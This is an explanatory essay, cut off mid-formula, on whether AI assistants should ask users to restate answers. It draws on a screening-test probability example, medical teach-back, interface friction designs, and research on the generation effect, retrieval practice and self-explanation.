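# Should AI assistants ask users to restate answers in their own words?

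## What would it mean for an assistant to ask for an answer back?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT normally stops once it has answered a question. A restatement request adds a turn in which the assistant asks the user to say in their own words what the answer means or why it holds. Doctors and teachers already make similar requests, and since 2025 companies and researchers have built them into assistants, mostly for students and beginning programmers. Supporters hope that users will understand more and, as a result, catch more of an AI system's mistakes. But someone who asks a question usually wants the answer and hasn't agreed to be tested on it.

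### A worked example

Suppose a user asks why most positive results from a screening test that sounds accurate are wrong. Of the people who take the test, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 91% of people without it (its specificity), so 9% of people without the disease get a false positive.

The clearest way to answer is to count people. Out of 1,000, ten have the disease, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 9%, or about 89, also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and nine of them, or about 9%, have the disease.

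In *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes giving this problem, with these figures, to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent answered that a woman with a positive mammogram had an 80% to 90% chance of having breast cancer, and another 19% answered 1%. Gigerenzer attributes the errors to the percentages. A figure like "90% of the ill" leaves out how many people are ill, so the reader has to multiply the prevalence back in, while counts like 9 and 89 already include it. After the session, 87% of the gynaecologists could turn the percentages into counts and get the answer. A clear explanation can evidently help a good deal by itself, and a request to restate it has to add to that benefit.

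Now the assistant asks the user to explain, in their own words, why most of the positives are wrong. One user might write, "Most positives are false because the false positives outnumber the true ones." This is correct, but it only rearranges the words of the assistant's answer, and a user who understood nothing could have written it.

Another might write: "Nearly everyone who takes the test is healthy, so even if it gets only a few of them wrong, there are more false alarms than sick people." This reply contains no numbers, but it does give the cause, which is the size of the healthy group.

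A user could also write, "The test has a 9% false positive rate, so a positive result has only a 9% chance of being right. The error rate decides how far you can trust it." This reads as well as the causal reply and contains the right figure, but the explanation is wrong. The false positive rate is 9% and the share of positives that are correct is 9.2%, and the two are close only by coincidence.

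A further question can help to tell these users apart: what happens if 10% of the people tested have the disease? Out of 1,000, 100 are now ill and 90 of them test positive, while 900 are healthy and 81 of them test positive. So 90 of 171 positives are right, about 53%. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are ill, the share of positives that are right is

0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*)),

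and only *p* has changed. The same thing is easier to see in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of being ill by 0.90/0.09, which is 10, so odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9.

A user who understood that the figure is low because so many healthy people are tested can tell that it must now rise a lot, even without calculating it. A user who attributed the figure to the false positive rate will probably answer 9% again, because that rate hasn't changed. The assistant needs to ask because the copied sentence doesn't show which answer its writer would give. The follow-up isn't perfect, since a user can reach 53% by putting the new numbers into the old calculation, but that user can at least do something with the answer besides repeat it.

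Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, built much the same sequence into a chatbot for introductory physics. A student predicts what will happen in an everyday scene, explains the prediction without physics vocabulary, and then considers the same scene with one thing changed. For example, a student who has correctly said that nothing pushes a passenger forward on a bus moving at steady speed must then say what happens to the standing passenger if the floor becomes as slippery as ice. Some students would keep the correct idea and others would abandon it, and a single right-or-wrong question cannot detect that difference. Cho allows only one change at a time because, if two things changed together, nobody could trace a changed answer to a particular idea. Changing the prevalence from 1% to 10% while keeping the test the same follows that rule. However, Cho has run the chatbot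 only with simulated students, and wrote both their scripts and the scoring rules, so the work shows a way to build the question but provides no evidence about how real people answer it.

### Teach-back in medicine

Clinicians have an established way of asking for an answer back, called teach-back. The clinician explains something, then asks patients to say in their own words what they need to know or do. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes advice on teach-back, and much of it would also apply to an assistant.

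Asking "Do you understand?" does not count, because patients tend to say yes whether they do or not. Patients may look at a handout while they answer, since their memory isn't being tested, but they shouldn't read it out word for word. If they parrot the clinician's words, they may not have understood, so the clinician should explain it differently and ask again. AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings* also distinguishes teaching something back from repeating it.

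Clinicians are also advised to word the question so that the patient doesn't feel tested, for instance by asking what the patient will tell their partner about the visit. The purpose is to check how well the clinician explained things.

Alongside teach-back, AHRQ recommends a "show-me" method, in which patients demonstrate how they will take a medicine. Many patients correctly say how much they will take and when, but make mistakes when a clinician asks them to measure out the dose. The 10% question in the screening example is similar because the user has to apply the explanation to answer it.

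### The forms a request can take

Designers have to decide how hard the assistant should push. The gentlest option is an offer that the user can accept or ignore. ChatGPT's study mode comes close to this, because users get it only if they choose "Study and learn" from a menu. At launch, OpenAI said the mode ran on custom system instructions, which the model receives before the conversation starts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published an extract that includes an instruction to "confirm the user can restate or use the idea" after hard parts, which covers both the restatement and the follow-up question.

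In a plain request, the assistant asks the user to restate an answer without the user having asked it to. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built this kind of request into a study tool for university students. After each explanation, the agent asks the student to rephrase it in their own words, comments on the attempt, and decides whether to ask again.

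An explanation gate requires users to explain an output adequately before they can use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested one on novice programmers. When they tried to add AI-written code to their project, a window blocked them and asked them to explain the code's causal logic. A second language model scored each explanation from 1 to 5, with 3 needed to pass. Writing that clicking a button adds a course to the list earns a 1, because it only describes what is visible on the screen. An explanation that the code waits for the database to confirm the change before updating the screen, so that the two cannot disagree, earns a 3. In 62% of the rejected attempts, the programmers had repeated their prompt or the names of variables without explaining the cause.

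Timing is a separate decision. The assistant can ask before it shows its answer. Chen and Gero (2026) tried this with the "User Echo" interface in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. The user types a question and drafts a tentative answer, and only then gets a response, which starts with comments on the draft. This isn't restatement, since the user hasn't seen an answer yet, but it does prevent copying. In the screening example, it would also reveal the common guess of 80% to 90% before the explanation arrives.

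If the assistant asks for a restatement after giving its answer, the answer can stay on the screen or disappear. Leaving it visible lets the user check details, but also copy. Hiding it makes the task harder and tests memory as well as understanding, since a person may follow an explanation and forget the numbers a minute later. Assistants can also hide answers without asking for a restatement. Chen and Gero built one interface that blurs the response unless the user holds down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, and another that shows it for 15 seconds at a time.

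Assistants also differ in what they do with the reply. Eleftheriou and colleagues' agent corrects misunderstandings. Sankaranarayanan's gate responds to a failed attempt with two or three guiding questions that do not reveal the answer. Cho's agent is designed for measurement and gives no verdict until the conversation is over. A student who learns that an answer was right has no reason to go on reasoning. Withholding feedback looks risky for an assistant meant to leave people better informed. The user who confused the two nines would have rehearsed the mistake and left without a correction. Feedback can also fail, because the model has to recognise when a fluent reply is wrong.

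### Friction, offloading and outsourcing

All of these forms add friction, meaning effort or delay that a designer deliberately puts into an interaction. Chen and Gero reviewed 73 such designs from 24 papers and found that most made users contribute something, restricted access to content, or changed the form of the output. A restatement request makes users contribute, and a gate also restricts access. Chen and Gero count friction as productive only if the extra effort goes into the task, the user's reasoning or the content of the response. They rejected early designs that made the text shake or scrambled its capital letters, which slowed people down without giving them anything to think about. A restatement request can fail in the same way if the user's effort goes into finding wording that the assistant will accept.

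Friction is supposed to hand work back to the user, reversing what psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as the use of physical action to change a task's demands so that it takes less mental effort. Examples include tilting one's head to read a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder.

In *Offloading?*, Paul Kirschner objects to the way many writers now apply the word "offloading" to AI. Someone who writes down the intermediate steps of a sum has offloaded them, because the paper holds the numbers while the person goes on thinking. Someone who asks an AI system to summarise an article or explain a concept has handed over the thinking, which Kirschner calls outsourcing. In the screening example, jotting down "9" and "89" is offloading, while asking for the percentage and accepting it is outsourcing.

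Not everyone has adopted the distinction between offloading and outsourcing. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, including Risko, 2026) still uses "offloading" when a student has an AI system submit the whole answer. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Australian Network for Quality Digital Education, 2026) uses both terms and treats outsourcing as the detrimental kind of offloading.

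The line is also less sharp than Kirschner makes it. He first describes the calculator as a mere tool that leaves the thinking to its owner, and later as a form of outsourcing that makes people lose their arithmetic skills. Both descriptions seem fair, because a calculator takes over the whole exercise from a child learning to multiply but nothing that matters to an engineer checking a bridge. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same argument, that offloading is not harmful in itself and its effect depends on what a person hands over relative to the skill they are trying to build. The paper uses "answer offloading" for the harmful case, in which a learner requests the complete solution when they could have asked how to approach the problem.

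"Offloading" is useful as the general term, and "outsourcing" for cases where the assistant does the reasoning. An assistant normally asks for a restatement after the outsourcing has happened. It has already worked out why most of the positives are false, and it asks the user to go over part of that reasoning again.

### What the proposal assumes

The case for restatement requests rests on four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

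1. *Ready answers leave people understanding less.* Cash and colleagues expect people who hand relevant mental work entirely to AI to learn fewer skills, or to lose ones they have, though they think basic capacities such as working memory may prove more resilient and call it too early to know the long-term effects. A good deal turns on the comparison. The user with the screening question might otherwise have worked it out on paper, looked it up, or never found out at all.

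2. *Restating repairs this.* It is not enough that people who restate an answer understand it better than people who read it once and leave. Restating takes time, and the same minutes could go into reading the answer again or trying a second example. The repair also has to last until the assistant is gone, which is why researchers use an unaided test, one that people take without the assistant's help.

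3. *The understanding helps oversight*, that is, people's ability to check, correct or stop what AI systems do. Somebody who knows why rare diseases produce false alarms may well notice when an assistant calls a positive result 90% certain. It is a much longer step from there to finding the fault in a large program that an AI system wrote, and a request could make people better informed without helping them catch a single extra error.

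4. *The gain is worth the cost.* The cost includes time, annoyance, and the users who switch to an assistant that doesn't ask. AHRQ maintains that teach-back does not lengthen a visit once clinicians have made it routine. But a patient goes home to act on what the doctor said, with their health at stake, and a person who puts twenty questions to an assistant in a day may need to remember the answers to two of them.

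## Does producing material yourself make it easier to remember?

Psychologists have found that people remember material they produced better than material they read (the generation effect). People also remember more when they practice recalling material without looking at it (retrieval practice). Restating an assistant's answer resembles both, but it doesn't quite match the tasks in either set of experiments. How well the findings apply depends largely on whether the user can still see the answer.

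### The generation effect

*The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) tested whether the common belief in learning by doing holds for memory of words. Some earlier experimenters had let participants make up their own material, which made the comparison unreliable because people may choose words they would have remembered anyway. To get some participants to produce the same words that others read, Slamecka and Graf gave them a rule, a cue word and the first letter of the answer. For example, nearly everyone asked for a synonym of "rapid" that begins with *f* says "fast". In the reading condition, the card showed both "rapid" and "fast". Participants in both conditions said both words aloud once.

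In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 of these cards and then tried to pick the words they had read or generated out of sets of three. Students who had generated the words recognised more of them, and were more confident in their correct choices, than students who had read them. The advantage also appeared in four more experiments, including when each student did both tasks, when nobody warned them about a test, and when they had to recall the words instead of recognising them. In the last experiment, which used five rounds of rhyming pairs, students recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

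Producing a word mainly helped students remember that word. On a recognition test, they remembered the cue words no better after using them to generate an answer, although a later recall test made this less clear. If answers from an assistant work the same way, a user who restates why testing for a rare disease produces false alarms will remember that reason better, but not necessarily the test's sensitivity or anything else they left out.

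A meta-analysis by Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), also titled *The generation effect*, combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. This means the average person who generates material does better than about 66% of those who read it. In *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) found that people across 310 experiments remembered 58% of what they generated and 48% of what they read. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. When McCurdy and colleagues extrapolated to a study of unlimited size, the gap shrank from ten percentage points to eight.

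Several features of the experiments change the size of the gap:

- **Who does which task.** In McCurdy and colleagues' data, generating words adds 14 points when the same people generate some words and read others, but only seven when separate groups do each. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had already argued that experiments of the mixed kind inflate the effect, partly because people pay more attention to the items they generate. An assistant that asks about some answers and not others sets up the same mixture, so part of the gain on the restated answers could come at the expense of the rest.
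- **How much there is to remember.** Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, report that Bertsch and colleagues' average fell from 0.60 with 25 or fewer items to 0.09 with more than 50. That is discouraging for an assistant that wants a restatement of everything.
- **How long people have to remember it.** The benefit does not fade quickly. McCurdy and colleagues put it at ten points on immediate tests and 16 on tests more than a day later.
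- **How freely people can answer.** When participants had to recall words without any cues, they remembered 48% of the words they had generated under loose instructions, and about 30% of those they had generated from a rule, a cue and some of the letters. Restating an answer in one's own words leaves a lot of freedom, so this looks promising. But freedom also lets people choose words that are easy to remember, which is the problem Slamecka and Graf designed their task to avoid.

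Producing material also doesn't make it easier to remember if it is meaningless. McCurdy and colleagues found that generating real words improved memory by 13 points and generating numbers, such as the answers to sums, improved it by 21, but generating made-up words didn't improve it. Users who don't understand an answer may therefore gain little from restating it in their own words.

An assistant's answer is a connected text rather than a list of words, so Schindler and Richter's own meta-analysis is more relevant. It combined 20 studies, with 3,551 participants, in which people had to complete or reorder a passage to read it, for instance by filling in missing letters or putting jumbled sentences in order. The average benefit over reading the intact passage was 0.41, about the same as for words. But the average was only 0.28 in studies published after 2000, and there was almost no benefit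 for passages of more than 900 words. On questions that went beyond what the passage stated, the average benefit was 0.21, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though it was based on only six results.

The benefit also depended on the task. With informational passages, it was 0.77 for putting sentences in order and 0.23 for filling in missing letters. One explanation is that these passages already draw attention to individual facts, so readers gain most from a task that makes them connect the facts. If so, asking a user why most of the positive results are wrong should help more than asking what the answer said, because the user can answer the second question by swapping in synonyms.

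However, Schindler and Richter left out studies in which people read a text and then did something further with it, as users do when an assistant asks them to restate its answer. In generation experiments, people produce the material instead of reading it. An assistant comes closer to this when it asks users to attempt an answer before it gives one, as Chen and Gero's User Echo interface does. Even then, the user usually doesn't know the answer, whereas Slamecka and Graf's students already knew the word "fast".

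### Retrieval practice

In retrieval practice, by contrast, people have already read the material, as the user has. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then reread one passage for another seven minutes and wrote down everything they could remember of the other. Nobody told them what they had missed. They took a final test on both passages five minutes, two days or a week later.

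In a second experiment, 180 students had four study periods each. One group read the passage in all four, another read it in three and recalled it in the last, and the third read it once and then recalled it three times. The scores are the share of the passage's ideas that students recalled on the final test.

| What the students did | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
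| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Read four times | 83% | – | 40% |
| Read three times, recalled once | 78% | – | 56% |
| Read once, recalled three times | 71% | – | 61% |

Rereading leads to better recall at first because it shows people the whole passage again, while students who tried to recall it got back only about 70%. Five minutes later, people still remember most of that extra material. After a week, students who had spent four periods reading had lost about half of what they could have recalled at the start, while those who had recalled the passage three times had lost 14%. The rereading group had read the passage about 14 times, and the recall group between three and four times.

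This result means that if a user needs an assistant's answer only for the next few minutes, rereading it is a better use of time than restating it. It also means that a researcher who compares the two and tests people before they leave the room could conclude that restating does harm, even if it would have helped a week later.

Students' predictions were wrong about which method worked better. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had read the passage four times rated their chances of remembering it in a week at 4.8, while those who had recalled it three times rated theirs at 4.0, even though recall worked better. Users who feel well informed after reading an assistant's plain answers may be making the same mistake.

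Recalling facts about sea otters isn't the same as understanding them, and one group had already practised the task used as the final test. *Learning With Retrieval-Based Concept Mapping* (Blunt and Karpicke, 2014) describes two experiments the pair published in 2011 that address both problems. They compared recall with concept mapping, in which students draw a diagram of the ideas in a text and how they are linked. In the first experiment, the mapping group kept the text in front of them, while the recall group read it, wrote down what they remembered, then repeated both steps. Both groups had the same total time. A week later, the recall group scored 67% on short-answer questions, some of which required connecting several ideas from the text, and the mapping group scored 45%. In the second experiment, students did better after recall than after concept mapping, even when the final test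 was to draw a concept map from memory.

Most students again failed to predict the result. In the second experiment, 101 of 120 students did better with recall, but 90 of the 120 had predicted that mapping would work at least as well. *Science* published a critical comment on the work, and Karpicke and Blunt (2011) published a reply. One weakness is that the students who made maps got brief instructions and an example, so people with more practice at mapping might do better.

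Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined experiments that compared tests with further study, and found that tests helped more when people first had to recall the material than when they had to recognise it. An assistant should therefore help users remember more by asking them to write something than by giving them four options to click.

Tests can also help indirectly. In a review from the same year as their experiments, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) separate the direct effect of recalling something from the effects of testing on how people study. For example, students who expect regular tests study more. A user who knows that the assistant is likely to ask for a restatement may read the answer more carefully, and would then benefit even when it doesn't ask.

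### Why the two effects occur

Psychologists have not settled on an explanation for either effect. Extra rehearsal cannot easily explain the generation effect, because Slamecka and Graf had everyone say each word once and gave both groups the same time. Effort does not seem to be the reason either, since harder tasks should then help more, but easy and hard generation tasks both added about 17 or 18 points in McCurdy and colleagues' data. Another theory holds that people neglect the items they read in favour of those they generate. This would explain why the effect is smaller when separate groups read and generate, but not why a seven-point advantage remains.

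The evidence fits better with the account that Hirshman and Bjork defended, in which producing a word both makes it more distinctive and strengthens its connection to the cue. McCurdy and colleagues see support for this theory in the fact that the benefit appears in recognition and in recall with or without a cue, since these tests depend on the two processes to different degrees.

Roediger and Karpicke mention several possible reasons why retrieval practice works, including that recalling something now is practice for recalling it later and that it creates additional routes to the memory. Blunt and Karpicke instead emphasise thinking back to when one learned the material. They cite an experiment by Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) in which people completed word fragments. Those who tried to remember words they had seen earlier retained them better than those who filled in whatever came to mind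 first. Both groups produced words, so production alone cannot explain the difference. Rowland found some support for the idea that effort contributes to the benefit of retrieval practice, but only limited support for the existing theories.

Effort alone isn't reliably useful, which is the most important point for designing an assistant. Karpicke and Zaromb's result suggests that users' effort should go into remembering the answer, and that a request that only makes them work harder may add nothing.

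### Restating with the answer on screen or hidden

A user who restates an answer that is still on the screen is paraphrasing it. Some of the generation effect may apply because the user chooses the words, but the user hardly needs to remember anything while the answer is visible. If the assistant hides the answer, the user has to rebuild it from memory, and the findings on retrieval practice become relevant, including the poorer result in the first few minutes.

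The closest direct comparison is the second experiment in Blunt and Karpicke's 2014 paper. Students wrote paragraphs or drew concept maps, either with the text in front of them or without it. A week later, students who had worked without the text did better on questions about stated facts and on questions that required inferences. Whether they had written paragraphs or drawn maps made no difference. Blunt and Karpicke conclude that the benefit comes from retrieval rather than from the act of writing.

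This finding weighs against asking users to restate an answer they can still see, at least as an aid to memory. A user can spend two minutes on a careful paraphrase and remember little more than they would have after rereading the answer. But the students in the experiment wrote down what a passage said, without explaining it to anyone or getting comments. Explaining why something is true may help people understand it even with the text in view, which is a question for the research on self-explanation.

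Restating an answer while it is visible can still reveal a misunderstanding, as in teach-back, where patients may look at a handout. If the aim is for the user to remember the answer next week, the assistant should hide it before asking the user to restate it.

Hiding the answer may not be enough if the assistant immediately asks the user to restate it, because the user can repeat what is still in mind. Roediger and Karpicke had students solve multiplication problems for two minutes before recalling a passage, and Slamecka and Graf had students count backwards for 30 seconds before recall tests so that they couldn't rely on short-term memory. The assistant would follow the experiments more closely if it returned to the answer after the user had asked about something else.

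Roediger and Karpicke's students also practiced more than an assistant's users would. They spent seven to ten minutes on each attempt and tried to write down the whole passage, while an assistant can expect a sentence or two from a user. A short restatement of the central reason might provide most of the benefit, since the reason is what the user most needs to remember, but the experiments don't measure the effect of such brief practice.

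The form of the restatement seems to matter less. In their first experiment, Blunt and Karpicke had 32 students recall material by writing paragraphs or drawing concept maps. A week later, students answered 68% of the factual questions correctly after writing paragraphs and 62% after drawing maps. On inference questions, the scores were 84% and 82%. Neither difference was statistically reliable. An assistant could probably accept a list or a rough sketch instead of prose with little loss in what the user remembers.

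### Failed attempts, remembered errors and complex answers

People get no practice at recalling material when they can't remember it. Students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments remembered about 70% of the passage on their first attempt, and the researchers suspected that tests work best when people take them soon after learning and do fairly well on them. A user who can't recall an answer and gets no help has mostly wasted their time.

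Showing the answer again after the attempt can help users recall what they missed. Students in Blunt and Karpicke's study recalled 39% of the ideas in a text at first and 55% after rereading it for five minutes. An assistant could similarly hide its answer, ask the user to restate it, show the answer again for comparison, and perhaps ask for another restatement later.

A wrong restatement is a more serious problem than a blank one. If producing an explanation makes it easier to remember, the user who confused the two nines in the screening example may remember the wrong one. The classic experiments provide little evidence about this risk because their scoring captured only the benefits of producing correct material. Slamecka and Graf excluded words that students had generated incorrectly from their recognition scores, about 6% or 7% of the total in the first two experiments. Roediger and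 Karpicke gave points for correct ideas but didn't report what happened to mistaken ones.

Psychologists also disagree about whether retrieval practice works for complex material. Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued in 2015 that its benefit shrinks, and may even disappear, as material becomes more complex. They defined complexity as the number of elements a learner has to consider together to understand any of them. Even a long list of foreign words is simple in this sense, because students can learn each word separately. The screening problem is complex, because a learner has to consider the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate together. They relied heavily on experiments with worked examples (problems with their solutions written out), in which students who practised solving problems did no better than students who kept studying examples.

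Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied in the same year that van Gog and Sweller had no way of measuring this kind of complexity and had applied the idea inconsistently. The experiments with worked examples had not varied complexity, so they could not show that it caused the failures. Karpicke and Aue also pointed to studies the review had left out, in which retrieval did help with complex texts. They thought some of the failures occurred because students had to retrieve isolated words, or retrieve everything immediately after studying it.

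Karpicke and Aue make the stronger argument about texts. The 2011 experiments used science passages and questions that required inference, and recall still produced much better results. The case for recall is weaker for procedures, such as calculating the share of positive results that are correct, because remembering the explanation is only part of being able to do the calculation. For these problems, an assistant would do better to let the user study a second worked example before hiding anything.

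## Does explaining something build understanding, or only show where it is missing?

Explaining an answer, even one still on the screen, may teach people things they didn't learn from reading it, by making them work out why it is true. Or it may only show them that they understood less than they thought. Psychologists have mostly studied these two effects in separate experiments, and a restatement request could produce either effect without the other.

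### Learning by explaining to oneself

Much of the research on self-explanation, in which people explain to themselves how and why something works as they study it, goes back to a small physics study that Michelene Chi and colleagues published in 1989. Eight college students read part of a textbook and then talked through three worked examples. The four who did better on later problems (82% on average) had given about 15 explanations per example, while the other four (46%) had given about three. But the students chose how much to explain, so those who explained more may have been more able or more interested. They also spent longer on the examples, 13 minutes compared with 7, according to Matuschak, in *Chi et al*.

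In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues gave 24 eighth-grade students a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system. They asked 14 students to explain each sentence after reading it and the other ten to read the passage twice. The explainers' test scores rose by 32 percentage points and the rereaders' by 22. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the passage, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. Eight of the 14 explainers ended up correctly understanding that blood returns from the lungs to the heart before going to the rest of the body. Of the nine rereaders who didn't understand this at the start, only two learned it.

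Chi and colleagues did not count paraphrases as explanations. A student who read that the septum divides the heart into two sides and said that it "separates" them had only swapped one word for another. One student added that the septum is like a wall that stops the blood on the two sides from mixing, which she had to work out for herself. Among the students who had to explain, the four who made the most such inferences averaged 87, and all reached the correct picture. Four who made few averaged 29, and only one of them reached it.

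Chi and colleagues' experiment has some serious weaknesses. The explainers spent 125 minutes on the passage, while the rereaders spent 66. The researchers also stopped the explainers at 22 points to ask what a part of the system was for, and many of the harder test questions depended on this knowledge. Some of the gain may come from the extra time and well-aimed questions. An assistant that asks a user once what an answer means does much less than the researchers did.

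The proposed account of why explaining works is still plausible. Every text leaves things out, and a reader who tries to explain it has to supply the missing links. The students produced about 41% of their explanations by connecting a sentence to earlier ones, and at least 30% by connecting it to what they already knew. Explaining a little at a time also exposed conflicts between their wrong ideas and the text. One boy believed that blood went straight from the lungs to the body. When he read that it returned to the heart, he said that it must be "pumped through another time" and revised his idea of the route.

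About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong, but the mistakes didn't seem to harm learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that later sentences contradicted the mistakes and gave students a chance to correct them. This is mildly reassuring about wrong restatements, but a user who closes the window after restating one answer won't see any later text that might contradict a mistake.

### Explaining compared with paraphrasing

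Many users will paraphrase when an assistant asks them to put an answer in their own words. *Self-explaining in the Classroom* (Hausmann and VanLehn, 2007) compared paraphrasing with self-explanation among 104 physics students at the US Naval Academy. The students alternated between solving problems about electric fields and studying worked examples. After each segment of an example, about half explained the segment and the others paraphrased it. The examples included the reasons for each step for some students but not for others.

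This design tests two theories: that self-explanation works because it supplies missing information, or that it works because people produce the explanation themselves. Students who paraphrase a complete example should do just as well as students who self-explain under the first theory, and worse under the second.

Tutoring software added up each student's errors and requests for help. The explainers had lower totals than the paraphrasers, which supports the theory that producing the explanation matters. However, the effect was modest, and it was reliable for drawing the force on a particle but not for applying the definition of the electric field, the chapter's main principle. The students also had the software's help throughout, so this was not an unaided test.

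Hausmann and VanLehn describe two earlier experiments with different results. Brown and Kane (1988) told some young children that certain animals avoid being eaten by looking like a scary animal. They asked other children why a furry caterpillar would want to look like a snake. Of the children who worked out the answer, 85% could answer a similar question about new stories, compared with 45% of those who had heard the rule. The comparison slightly favors explaining because it leaves out the children who couldn't answer. Lovett (1992), however, found that students who read an experimenter's solution and explanation did about as well on probability problems as students who produced both themselves.

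Paraphrasing can help too. Ross, Watson and colleagues (2015) had students learn physics from a simulation. Both the students who paraphrased their assignments and those who predicted and explained the results scored higher than a control group and judged their own performance more accurately.

In 2013, John Dunlosky and four colleagues rated ten study techniques. They gave self-explanation a moderate rating and summarising a low one, mainly because many people summarise badly. In one experiment they reviewed, undergraduates summarised web pages about logical fallacies as if explaining them to a friend, and learned no more overall than students who only read the pages. For one of the fallacies, only 64% of the summaries contained the correct definition. Students who wrote better summaries did better on the tests, though they may have understood more to begin with. Younger students often need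 hours of training before summarising helps them.

Using one's own words does seem better than copying. In another experiment in the review, high-school students read a 2,000-word text and wrote three lines about each page. Those who summarised the page remembered more than those who copied out its three most important lines. But people can summarise a text by selecting and shortening what is there, without adding the reasons that an explanation requires. People asked to explain may also paraphrase instead. In a 1997 study, ninth graders who were weak at algebra produced many more paraphrases than explanations.

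When an assistant has fully explained something, a user who restates the reason correctly may only be paraphrasing. The assistant should therefore prefer questions it hasn't yet answered, like the one about a 10% disease rate in the screening example.

### How much explaining helps

Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from 64 research reports, with 5,917 participants. People asked to explain the material to themselves scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average than the comparison group, which puts a typical explainer ahead of about 71% of that group. The size of the benefit depended on what the comparison group did.

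| Comparison | Average benefit (standard deviations) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The other group got no extra explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| The other group read a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| The other group used another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| Explainers took longer | 0.72 | 16 |
| Both groups took the same time | 0.41 | 5 |

The first figure is reliably larger than the next two. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Most studies didn't report study times in enough detail to compare them. In one experiment that controlled for time, children who explained their solutions learned about as much as children who used the extra minutes to solve more problems.

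The 0.35 figure is probably a better guide for AI assistants than the overall average, because their users have already received an explanation. But it comes from comparing people who explained with people who read an explanation, and a restatement request has the same person do both. Silke Schworm and Alexander Renkl (2006) tested something closer to this combination. Student teachers compared pairs of example problems, and some had to explain why one was better designed. These students learned more, but only if they couldn't open the researchers' explanation. Those who could presumably made little effort to think of their own.

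This is a problem for any assistant that answers first and asks afterwards. Young Hoan Cho and David Jonassen (2012) found a possible way around it. In their experiment, reading an explanation worked as well as producing one, but students did better when they produced their own and then compared it with the one provided. An interface like User Echo could ask users to do the same, at least when they know enough to try.

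The wording of the request matters too. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports Bisra and colleagues' averages for different kinds of request. The average benefit was 0.87 for asking people to define or elaborate a particular concept, 0.68 for asking them to explain a part of the material (such as a paragraph), and 0.42 for asking them to justify a choice. The averages for asking people to reflect on their own planning or performance (0.19) and for letting them pick an explanation from a list (0.24, from just two studies) were not distinguishable from zero. So "Why does it matter how many people have the disease?" looks like a better question than "How well did you follow that?"

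These gains may not carry over unchanged to everyday use. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate benefits on immediate tests but much less evidence of benefits in classrooms or after a delay. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) also points to a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning and made others worse.

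### Discovering that you don't understand

Explaining something can be useful even to people who learn nothing from it, if it shows them that they need to learn more. The best-known evidence comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these things worked. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

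Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel that they understand Bluetooth, and a user who has pasted in an assistant's code and seen it run may feel the same about the code.

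*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites evidence that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding of something when someone has just explained it to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. For example, trying to explain a zipper lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. At least part of the effect must therefore be a more general loss of confidence. This casts doubt on researchers' assumption, held for two decades, that the ratings fall because people run into particular gaps as they explain.

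A user who feels less sure after being asked to restate an answer may still not know what they misunderstood. The assistant may have to point to the missing step. It is also unclear how often users would notice a gap while the answer is on the screen. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to explain how zippers work from what they already knew, but a user who gets stuck can read the next line of the answer.

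### Waiting before asking

Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident before. What matters is calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches what they know. Researchers measure it in two ways. Absolute accuracy compares the score people expect with the score they get. Relative accuracy is about whether people can tell which topics they know better, and psychologists often measure it with a statistic called gamma:

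γ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

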